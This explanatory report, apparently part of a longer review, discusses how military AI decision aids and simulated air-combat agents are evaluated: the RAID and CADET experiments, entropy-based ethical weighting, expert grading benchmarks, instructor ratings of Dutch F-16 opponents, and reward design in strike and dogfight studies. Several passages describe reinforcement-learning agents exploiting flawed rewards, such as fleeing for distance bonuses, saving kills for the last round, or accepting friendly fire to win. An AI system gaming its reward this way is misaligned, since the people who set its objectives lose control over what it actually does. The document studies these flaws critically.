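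In the second experiment's nine pairs, Blue averaged 75.5 points with RAID and 72.3 with the staff. The standard deviation was 10. Ownby and Kott give a statistical significance of 81 per cent, short of the customary 95. If the standard deviation refers to the differences within pairs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for RAID's advantage runs from −4.5 to 10.9 points. Over both experiments, Blue scored higher with RAID in 11 of 18 pairs. If RAID and the staff were equally good advisers, a result at least this favourable to RAID would occur about 24 per cent of the time.

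The programme aimed for a small staff with RAID to score as high as a larger staff without it. The results suggest that RAID was at least not much worse than four experts, but they are weak evidence that it was better. The two averages also do not show whether the extra 3.2 points came from faster progress, more kills or fewer deaths.

Commanders had to follow RAID's general recommendations and could depart from them only as far as necessary to carry them out. Without this rule, a skilled commander could have made up for bad advice or ignored good advice, and the score would have depended less on RAID. But the Army expects commanders to change a plan that stops working, and the rule prevented them from rejecting advice that no longer served the mission. The experiment therefore shows how well RAID's advice worked when commanders followed it. Commanders free to ignore it might have done better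 or worse.

### How one weight can reverse a ranking

Suppose Blue defends the same buildings in two battles. In this invented example, full mission progress is worth 50 points, each Red fighter killed adds 0.5 and each Blue soldier lost deducts 1. The last two rows show the total score if each civilian death deducts 2 points and if it deducts 4.

| | Battle A | Battle B |
|---|---|---|
| Mission progress | 90% | 80% |
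| Red fighters killed | 40 | 30 |
| Blue soldiers lost | 6 | 8 |
| Civilians killed | 5 | 1 |
| Score at 2 points per civilian | 49 | 45 |
| Score at 4 points per civilian | 39 | 43 |

Before any deduction for civilian deaths, battle A scores 45 + 20 − 6 = 59 points and battle B scores 40 + 15 − 8 = 47. A leads by 12 points but has four more civilian deaths, so the two battles tie when the deduction is 12 ÷ 4 = 3 points per death. A ranks higher with a smaller deduction and B with a larger one.

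If each civilian death is weighted at 4 points, it counts as much as the loss of four Blue soldiers or 8 percentage points of mission progress. More simulated battles could reduce the uncertainty in the casualty figures, but choosing between a weight of 2 and a weight of 4 is a moral judgement that officers reviewing the formula would have to make.

### Ethical attributes in simulated command

A commander cannot personally judge every choice in thousands of simulated battles. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (Akay, Tolley and Abbass, 2025) therefore proposes using human judgement before and after the simulation. People first decide which ethical attributes to measure and how. The computer then explores many situations and returns a few options for the commander to choose from.

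Some attributes are fairly easy to measure. Harm to non-combatants, for example, could be divided into physical, functional, economic, psychological and social harm, with one or more measures for each. Proportionality is harder to measure because someone has to judge whether the harm from an attack is excessive for the military advantage expected, and harm and advantage are different kinds of things. If nobody can design an acceptable metric for a principle, Akay and colleagues leave that principle for the commander to assess before choosing. They do not say which principles these are, and they assume for the rest of the paper that good metrics exist.

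Their main contribution is a way to calculate weights without asking a person each time. In their invented example, commanders want to know which of two kinds of scenario better suits an autonomous weapon. The simulation gives the following averages and variances.

| Measure | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average force protection | 15 | 8 |
| Average proportionality | 4 | 10 |
| Variance of force protection | 7.0 | 2.5 |
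| Variance of proportionality | 1.0 | 4.0 |

One method uses entropy, a measure of how evenly a quantity is spread. For each attribute, it first calculates each scenario's share *p* of the total variance, which for force protection is 7.0 ÷ 9.5 = 0.74 and 0.26. It then calculates:

*E* = −Σ *p* log *p*

Weight = *E* ÷ sum of *E* over all attributes

Each scenario's score is the weighted sum of its two averages, with a weight of 0.54 for force protection and 0.46 for proportionality. A second method compares the entropies with each other, and a third compares the variance shares with an expert's earlier estimates.

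| Method | Weight of force protection | Weight of proportionality | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.54 | 0.46 | 9.94 | 8.92 |
| Difference in entropy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.50 | 9.00 |
| Difference from expert's estimates | 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | 9.86 |

The third method reverses the ranking. Scenario 1 ranks higher whenever force protection has more than about 46 per cent of the weight, so even the first two results are close to reversing.

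Akay and colleagues argue that an attribute should count for less if it hardly varies, and they give the example of casualties that remain high in every scenario. This makes sense for choosing between options with equal losses, because the losses don't distinguish them. But a commander who saw that every option would destroy half the force might reject them all, and a ranking cannot show that none is acceptable.

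The entropy formula does not even follow this principle, because entropy is highest when the shares are equal. Casualties that varied by the same small amount in every scenario would receive as much weight as the formula can give. The expert-based method has a different problem in that it gives an attribute more weight when the expert's estimates are further from the simulation. An expert could value both attributes equally and still give proportionality 93 per cent of the weight by misjudging how much it varies.

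Akay and colleagues add that an autonomous system could use the same calculation to decide whether to fire at a target. In that case no commander would review the options afterwards, and any principle without a metric would have no effect on the decision.

### Disagreement, familiar doctrine and unseen outcomes

Replacing formulas with expert judges brings its own problems. CADET's judges differed widely in their grades and comments on the same plan. More specific questions help only in part, as *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) shows. This benchmark tests whether language models can analyse a military problem before anyone proposes a solution. Experts wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for ten invented crises. To meet one of them, an analysis must recognise the tension between protecting civilians now and preparing for a possible later order to change the regime.

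This comes much closer to testing an understanding of the operation's purpose than a casualty count does. Yet when four qualified planners graded the same 190 items, their agreement was only 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best of twenty models got 62 per cent of the items right. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did not have human planners write analyses for comparison, so it is unclear how good 62 per cent is.

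Experts may also prefer what they know. In RAID, the human staff often applied a familiar pattern or doctrine to the enemy and then discounted evidence against it. According to Kott, Buchler and Schaefer, this led to gross errors against inventive opponents. Officers who grade plans could make the same mistake, for example by marking down the northern route that a TigerClaw agent found in OpSim simply because the human plan went another way. But their caution can be justified, since doctrine may reflect problems that a simulator leaves out.

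Letting experts discuss their grades might not solve this. In an experiment from a related DARPA programme, three of seven episodes of collaboration improved a commander's understanding of the battle, two distracted the commander and two reinforced a wrong interpretation. Judges should therefore record their own grades before discussing them.

Judging a plan by both doctrine and a simulated battle helps only if the two measures are independent. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (2026) describes a planner whose plans get a doctrine score and a separate wargame check based on a simple attrition model. But the wargame check adjusts each side's combat power for how well its plan follows doctrine. A plan that follows doctrine therefore has an advantage in both tests, and agreement between them is weak evidence that the plan is good.

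CADET's judges also graded plans without seeing how they turned out. This protected them from hindsight, since a good plan can fail through bad luck and a poor one can succeed because the enemy blunders. But the judges had to imagine how the enemy would react, and nobody tested whether they were right. Instructor pilots who rate air combat agents can see how the agents actually behave. Researchers could have fought CADET's plans and the staffs' plans against a live Red team and compared the battle scores with the judges' grades. A plan with high grades and a poor score could have pointed to a mistake by the judges, a fault in the simulator or a badly chosen weight in the battle score.

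How much freedom judges have also affects how consistent they are. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) tested this with AI referees on 378 player actions from nine games, keeping every dice roll fixed. When the referees could only adjust odds set by a rulebook, rerunning the same referee changed 3 to 6 per cent of the outcomes. When they set the odds themselves, rerunning changed 14 to 16 per cent. RAID's formula resembles a rulebook, while CADET's overall grades gave the judges much more freedom.

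Similar totals can hide differences in individual results. A panel of four AI referees changed 40 of the rulebook's outcomes, but the number of successful actions rose by only 8, because 24 failures became successes and 16 successes became failures. CADET and the human staffs could likewise have had nearly equal average grades even if the judges strongly preferred CADET's plan in some scenarios and the staff's in others.

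Epstein had no correct answers or human referees to compare against, so the results cannot show which rulings were right or how consistent officers would be. But the method would be easy to apply to officers. No officer in the CADET experiment graded the same plan twice, so the 2-point spread could reflect differences between the plans, different standards among the officers, or grades that the same officer would have changed a week later.

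## Air combat agents rated by instructor pilots

Researchers at the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR had F-16 pilots fight machine-made opponents in a simulator. Instructor pilots then rated recordings of the opponents' behaviour, whereas the officers in the CADET experiment had graded written plans without seeing how they turned out. The NLR project had earlier compared agents by win rate, so it provides both combat scores and expert ratings, though for different agents.

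### Selecting from rules that people wrote

The Dutch agents learn by dynamic scripting, a form of reinforcement learning (RL) that builds behaviour from hand-written rules, each linking a condition to an action. Toubman, Roessingh and colleagues (2015), in *Rewarding Air Combat Behavior in Training Simulations*, give two examples: fire at an enemy within 80 km if missiles remain, and turn right 180 degrees when a missile approaches.

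Before each simulated battle, the algorithm draws a set of rules, called a script. Every rule has a weight, and rules with higher weights are more likely to enter the script. After the battle, the algorithm changes the weights of the rules that contributed. Toubman (2020), in *Calculated Moves*, a doctoral thesis, gives the formula, in which the reward lies between 0 and 1:

Weight change = the larger of 100 × (reward − 0.5) and −25

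A reward of 1 adds 50 points and a reward of 0 deducts 25. The deduction is smaller so that one unlucky defeat does not eliminate a rule that usually works.

The algorithm cannot invent rules, so developers add variants of existing ones, such as ones with a different turning angle or firing distance, and the agent learns which to prefer. Instructors can read the resulting script, unlike the weights of a neural network.

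### Rewarding a good shot that misses

Even a well-aimed missile can miss. In the 2015 simulation, its probability of kill, the chance that it destroys its target, falls steadily with the distance *d* it has flown:

Probability of kill = (80 km − *d*) ÷ 80 km

A missile that flies 20 km has a 75 per cent chance and one that flies 60 km has 25 per cent. If an agent earns points only for hits, it will sometimes learn from a lucky long shot and unlearn a good short one. Toubman and colleagues compared three rewards:

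- **Winning only.** The agents receive 1 for a win and 0 for a defeat.
- **Domain knowledge.** Winning counts for three quarters of the reward. The rest depends on time and missiles: a winning team should be quick and fire little, while a losing team should hold out and fire a lot.
- **Probability of kill.** The agents receive credit for the quality of their shots, whether or not the missiles would have hit.

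For the third reward, the researchers made the missiles harmless during training so that the battle continued after each one arrived. They based the reward on each missile's probability of kill instead of a random hit or miss. The first missile's reward is its probability of kill, and each later missile's reward is its probability multiplied by the credit left, which is 1 minus the rewards already given. In an example from Toubman's thesis, a first missile with a probability of 0.1 brings a reward of 0.1, and a second with a probability of 0.8 brings 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If the same team fired both, it receives 0.82, which is the chance that at least one would have hit (1 − 0.9 × 0.2).

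In the 2015 experiment, two learning fighters faced one scripted opponent that used one of four tactics. The researchers repeated the training 150 times for each combination of reward and tactic. Once learning had levelled off, agents with the probability-of-kill reward performed 10.9 to 15.0 per cent better than those rewarded only for winning, and 10.0 to 19.4 per cent better than those with the domain-knowledge reward. The reward had a significant effect against all four tactics (*p* ≤ 0.005) in an analysis of variance, which tests whether groups differ by more than the variation within them would explain.

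Toubman's thesis reports a later version of the experiment with a different missile model. The table gives the win rates at the end of training.

| Opponent's tactic | Winning only | Domain knowledge | Probability of kill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 71.5% | 72.8% | 79.2% |
| Close range | 64.5% | 61.0% | 72.3% |
| Evasive | 57.1% | 57.4% | 68.3% |
| Mixed | 60.9% | 58.6% | 66.0% |
| Average | 63.5% | 62.5% | 71.5% |

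The average gain of 8 percentage points over the win-only reward is well established. With 600 training runs per reward, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 8 ± 1.6 points.

The cause of the gain is less certain, because the three rewards also change the weights by different amounts. Suppose a script's shots give it a 40 per cent chance of winning. Under the win-only reward, its rules gain an average of 0.4 × 50 − 0.6 × 25 = 5 points per battle. Under the probability-of-kill reward, they lose 100 × (0.5 − 0.4) = 10 points. The win-only reward strengthens any script that wins more than a third of its battles, while the probability-of-kill reward strengthens only those with a better than even chance of winning. Some of the improvement may come from this stricter standard rather than from removing luck.

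The formula also removes the domain-knowledge reward's distinctions between defeats. A defeat earns a reward of at most 0.25, and the formula deducts 25 points for any reward at or below that level. The agents therefore learn nothing from the difference between losing in one minute and holding out for ten. Toubman attributes the poor result to the added terms for time and missiles, but those terms had no effect after a defeat.

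In both versions of the experiment, the first hit decides the battle, so every win means one enemy aircraft hit and no friendly aircraft lost, and the win rate is a casualty measure. Toubman and colleagues acknowledge that all three rewards encourage optimal behaviour, although training requires realistic behaviour. They say they chose optimal behaviour because it is easier to quantify. In the thesis's conclusions, Toubman describes a missile's probability of kill as a proxy for what matters in a simulator, which is the training's value to the pilots.

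### F-16 pilots against eight opponents

For the validation study, Toubman began with four opponents that professionals had written for training. Each controls four aircraft and starts in a different formation. Toubman then used dynamic scripting to generate a counterpart for each, with the same starting formation.

In early trials, a generated aircraft that was attacking one enemy while another attacked it sometimes switched back and forth between attacking and defending itself. Toubman thought this might be quite effective in automated battles but was unacceptable against human pilots, because no human flies that way. A win rate could not have revealed the fault and might even have been higher because of it. Toubman removed the fault by having the algorithm assemble finite-state machines, in which an aircraft is in one state at a time, such as attacking or defending, and leaves it only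 under set conditions.

The generated opponents trained for 40 battles against each of two enemy formations. They trained with the win-only reward because Toubman could not get the probability-of-kill reward to work in this simulator. The instructor pilots therefore never rated agents trained with the reward that had produced the highest win rates.

Sixteen active F-16 pilots of the Royal Netherlands Air Force took part, and a former pilot stood in for one who had to leave. They flew in teams of four against up to eight opponents in random order, without knowing which opponents were generated by software. Five other F-16 pilots, all qualified weapons instructors, then rated recordings of the battles. A trial with two more instructors had shown that three hours was too short to rate all 33 recordings, so Toubman used 16, from two teams that had faced all eight opponents.

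The instructors answered nine questions on a scale from 1 to 5. The table covers six of them. Each difference is the average rating of the generated opponents minus that of the expert-written opponents, with its 90 per cent confidence interval.

| Behaviour rated | Expert-written | Generated | Difference | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red was close enough to matter | 3.18 | 3.92 | 0.74 (0.23 to 1.25) | 1.00 | Different |
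| Red threatened Blue when Blue fired | 2.26 | 2.71 | 0.45 (0.03 to 0.87) | 0.80 | Undecided |
| Red reacted to the reach of Blue's weapons | 2.75 | 3.33 | 0.58 (0.21 to 0.95) | 0.73 | Different |
| Red's flying was physically realistic | 3.82 | 3.70 | −0.12 (−0.48 to 0.25) | 0.70 | Equivalent |
| Red was intelligent | 2.86 | 2.96 | 0.10 (−0.25 to 0.45) | 0.68 | Equivalent |
| Red tested the pilots' skills | 3.81 | 3.63 | −0.18 (−0.50 to 0.12) | 0.60 | Equivalent |

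The ratings were also equivalent on the other three questions, which makes six out of nine.

### How an equivalence test works

An ordinary significance test assumes that two groups are equal and looks for evidence that they differ. As with the CADET grades, failing to find that evidence does not prove the groups are equal. A researcher who wanted to find no significant difference could do so by asking very few pilots.

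An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first sets a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter, and assumes that the true difference is at least that large. Two one-sided tests then check whether the data rule this out in both directions. At the usual 5 per cent level, both succeed only if the whole 90 per cent confidence interval lies within the margin. A small sample widens the interval, which makes equivalence harder to show.

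The question about Red's threat to Blue illustrates the difference. The interval reaches 0.87, beyond the margin of 0.80, so the ratings have not been shown to be equivalent. But the difference is not significant in an ordinary test either, because the wider 95 per cent interval, from −0.05 to 0.95, includes zero. Someone who relied on the ordinary test might have reported that the two kinds of opponent were equally threatening, when the sample was too small to tell.

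The finding of equivalence depends on the margin, however. Toubman calculated the margin from the ratings, and it is between 0.9 and 1.0 standard deviations for every question, so the more the ratings vary, the larger the difference that counts as negligible. For the question about Red's distance, the margin is a whole step on a five-step scale. With a fixed margin of half a step, the ratings would be equivalent on only three questions: physical realism, intelligence and one that the table leaves out.

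The intervals are probably also too narrow. The calculation treats up to 52 answers per question as independent, but they come from five instructors watching two teams, and the instructors agreed only moderately with one another.

### More threatening, but no better as a test

Toubman regards the two significant differences as a good sign because the generated opponents seemed more challenging. They came closer and responded more to Blue's weapons, as one might expect from agents trained to win. But the instructors did not think these opponents tested the pilots' skills any better, and the average rating on that question was slightly lower, so an opponent can put more pressure on trainees without teaching them more.

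The generated opponents also scored about as well for intelligence as the opponents they were compared with, but both kinds scored just below the middle of the scale.

The study provides less evidence about learning than the six equivalent ratings suggest. Toubman took the rules from the expert-written opponents, added small variations, and kept the highest-weighted version of each rule, so the generated opponents were bound to resemble the originals. A third group, with variants chosen at random, would have shown how much the 80 training battles contributed. The ratings also provide little evidence about agents such as those in TigerClaw, because their neural networks start without any expert rules.

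The instructors' comments include information missing from both the ratings and a casualty count. One instructor found several manoeuvres by generated opponents interesting for training but unrealistic, because they seemed to bring no tactical advantage. Others disliked relying on gut feeling because they had been trained to work with measurable quantities, but they accepted that nobody would have needed their judgement if numbers could fully describe the behaviour. Toubman concludes that the generated opponents are valid for training "to a moderate extent".

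### What fighter pilots want from a synthetic opponent

Experienced pilots from the Swedish Air Force and the aircraft maker Saab have described what would make such agents useful. Three gave interviews, and 25 completed a survey in which they rated how important various abilities were for three stages of training.

In basic training, where pilots learn to operate an aircraft and its sensors, they want predictable opponents. An enemy that flies a fixed route is often enough, and a clever one would be a distraction. In mission training, they want opponents that use advanced tactics, exploit trainees' errors, vary their behaviour between runs and follow the doctrine of the air force they represent. At every stage, the pilots consider it important that instructors can explain an agent's decisions afterwards, such as why it fired a missile at a particular moment.

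They also want opponents to make mistakes. Human role-players sometimes make a small error on purpose to see whether the trainee takes advantage of it. An agent that did this well would lose more aircraft than one that never erred, so any score based on losses would rank it lower. One pilot thought the ideal opponent would act like a good instructor and adapt to what the trainee needs to learn.

As teammates, agents need to understand what the humans around them intend. A small experiment tested this in an air policing task without shooting. Three agents had to intercept three intruders and escort them away. They trained with a shared reward for keeping a defender close to each intruder. Three simulator engineers then took turns replacing one of the agents, for five runs each. Two of the engineers were experienced pilots, though not fighter pilots.

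Mixed teams and teams of agents both succeeded in 80 per cent of their runs, but the humans and the agents flew differently. When two aircraft headed for the same intruder, the humans were quicker to notice and choose another. The agents sometimes carried on, which was the humans' main complaint. The agents also turned almost constantly, while the humans mostly flew straight.

Both problems can be traced to the design. Each second, the agents chose which way to turn and how tightly, and nothing in the reward discouraged needless manoeuvres. They did not explicitly choose targets, so they had none to announce. If an agent instead selected an intruder and left the steering to other software, it could send its choice to its teammates over a data link. The humans thought such messages would have made coordination easier.

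### Risk and intent in strike planning

In *Air Dominance Through Machine Learning*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) trained agents on simplified missions against surface-to-air missile sites. The agents learned to cooperate, with strike aircraft using the effects of jammers and decoys. But the researchers found that reward functions can change behaviour drastically and often unexpectedly, and they advise designers to make sure the reward accurately captures risk and intent. The ReLeGSim developers also list badly defined rewards among the reasons for unrealistic behaviour.

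An invented mission shows how much can depend on one number. Destroying a missile site scores 100 points, and staying at base scores zero. A direct attack succeeds 60 per cent of the time, and otherwise the strike aircraft is lost. Support from a jammer raises the success rate to 90 per cent, but exposing the jammer subtracts 40 points.

| Deduction for a lost aircraft | Direct attack | Attack with jammer | Best choice | Aircraft lost per mission |
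|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 52 | 48 | Direct attack | 0.4 |
| 100 | 20 | 40 | Attack with jammer | 0.1 |
| 600 | −180 | −10 | Stay at base | 0 |

The deduction represents the commander's willingness to take risks, and the right value depends on the purpose of the mission. If other aircraft must pass the site that night, staying at base may do far more harm than losing one strike aircraft. If the site can wait a week, a 10 per cent risk may be too high. The probabilities matter just as much, and there is little real experience to estimate them from. Zhang and colleagues note that air forces have flown very few missions against air defences by the standards of machine learning datasets, and that almost all of those missions succeeded.

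In *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues (2025) taught simulated fighters to escape. In the basic version, an agent could only lose points: 2 for being shot down or for destroying a friendly aircraft, and 5 for leaving the map. The researchers then tried adding 0.1 points for every step spent more than 13 km from the enemy. Battles lasted up to 300 steps, and 20 steps at that distance were enough to make up for being shot down, or 50 for leaving the map. Agents given this bonus survived for less time in training than those that could only lose points. When the bonus also required high speed, they flew off the map more often.

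The reward for attacking may contain a similar flaw. Selmonaj and colleagues wanted to encourage efficient use of ammunition, but the formula they print for a kill adds the share of ammunition already used:

Ammunition bonus = (initial ammunition − remaining ammunition) ÷ initial ammunition

If the software uses this formula, a kill with the last round earns almost a full point more than a kill with the first. A table of kills and losses would not show the wasted ammunition.

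### Aircraft lost to friendly fire

Selmonaj and colleagues also count how many aircraft each side loses to its own fire. Their simulation has two types of fighter, a nimble one with rockets and a slower one with a longer-range cannon. A cannon burst can destroy anything in a cone in front of the aircraft, including a teammate.

Total losses combine two different problems. The following figures are invented.

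| Losses in 100 battles | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Shot down by the enemy | 55 | 35 |
| Shot down by a teammate | 5 | 25 |
| Total | 60 | 60 |

Policy A needs to improve at avoiding enemy fire. Policy B avoids it well but has not learned to hold fire when a teammate is in the way. A human pilot would have good reason to refuse to fly with Policy B, even though the two policies' totals are equal. Enemy losses also need to be broken down by cause, because an enemy aircraft may have been shot down by its own side or flown off the map, which this simulation counts as destruction.

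In the basic reward for attacking, an agent that shoots down a teammate loses 2 points and the victim loses nothing. Another version also takes 2 points from the victim, to give agents a reason to stay out of one another's line of fire. In 1,000 test battles between teams of two, friendly fire was less frequent with this version. But the agents also became more cautious in general, shooting down slightly fewer enemies, losing slightly fewer aircraft to enemy fire, and fighting noticeably more draws.

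Selmonaj and colleagues kept the basic reward, concluding that accepting some risk of friendly fire can improve combat performance. That follows if performance means winning simulated battles, but an air force might well accept more draws to have fewer pilots killed by their own side. The separate friendly-fire count at least shows this trade-off.

The researchers then trained a commander agent that tells each fighter whether to escape or which enemy to attack. It gains a point for each enemy shot down and loses one for each of its own aircraft destroyed, whether by the enemy or by friendly fire. Sending two fighters at the same enemy from opposite sides could put each in the other's line of fire. In battles between teams of three, the best version won 63.7 per cent, lost 16.2 per cent and drew the rest. A battle counts as a win if all enemy aircraft are destroyed, so these wins can include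 battles in which the commander's own fighters shot each other down.
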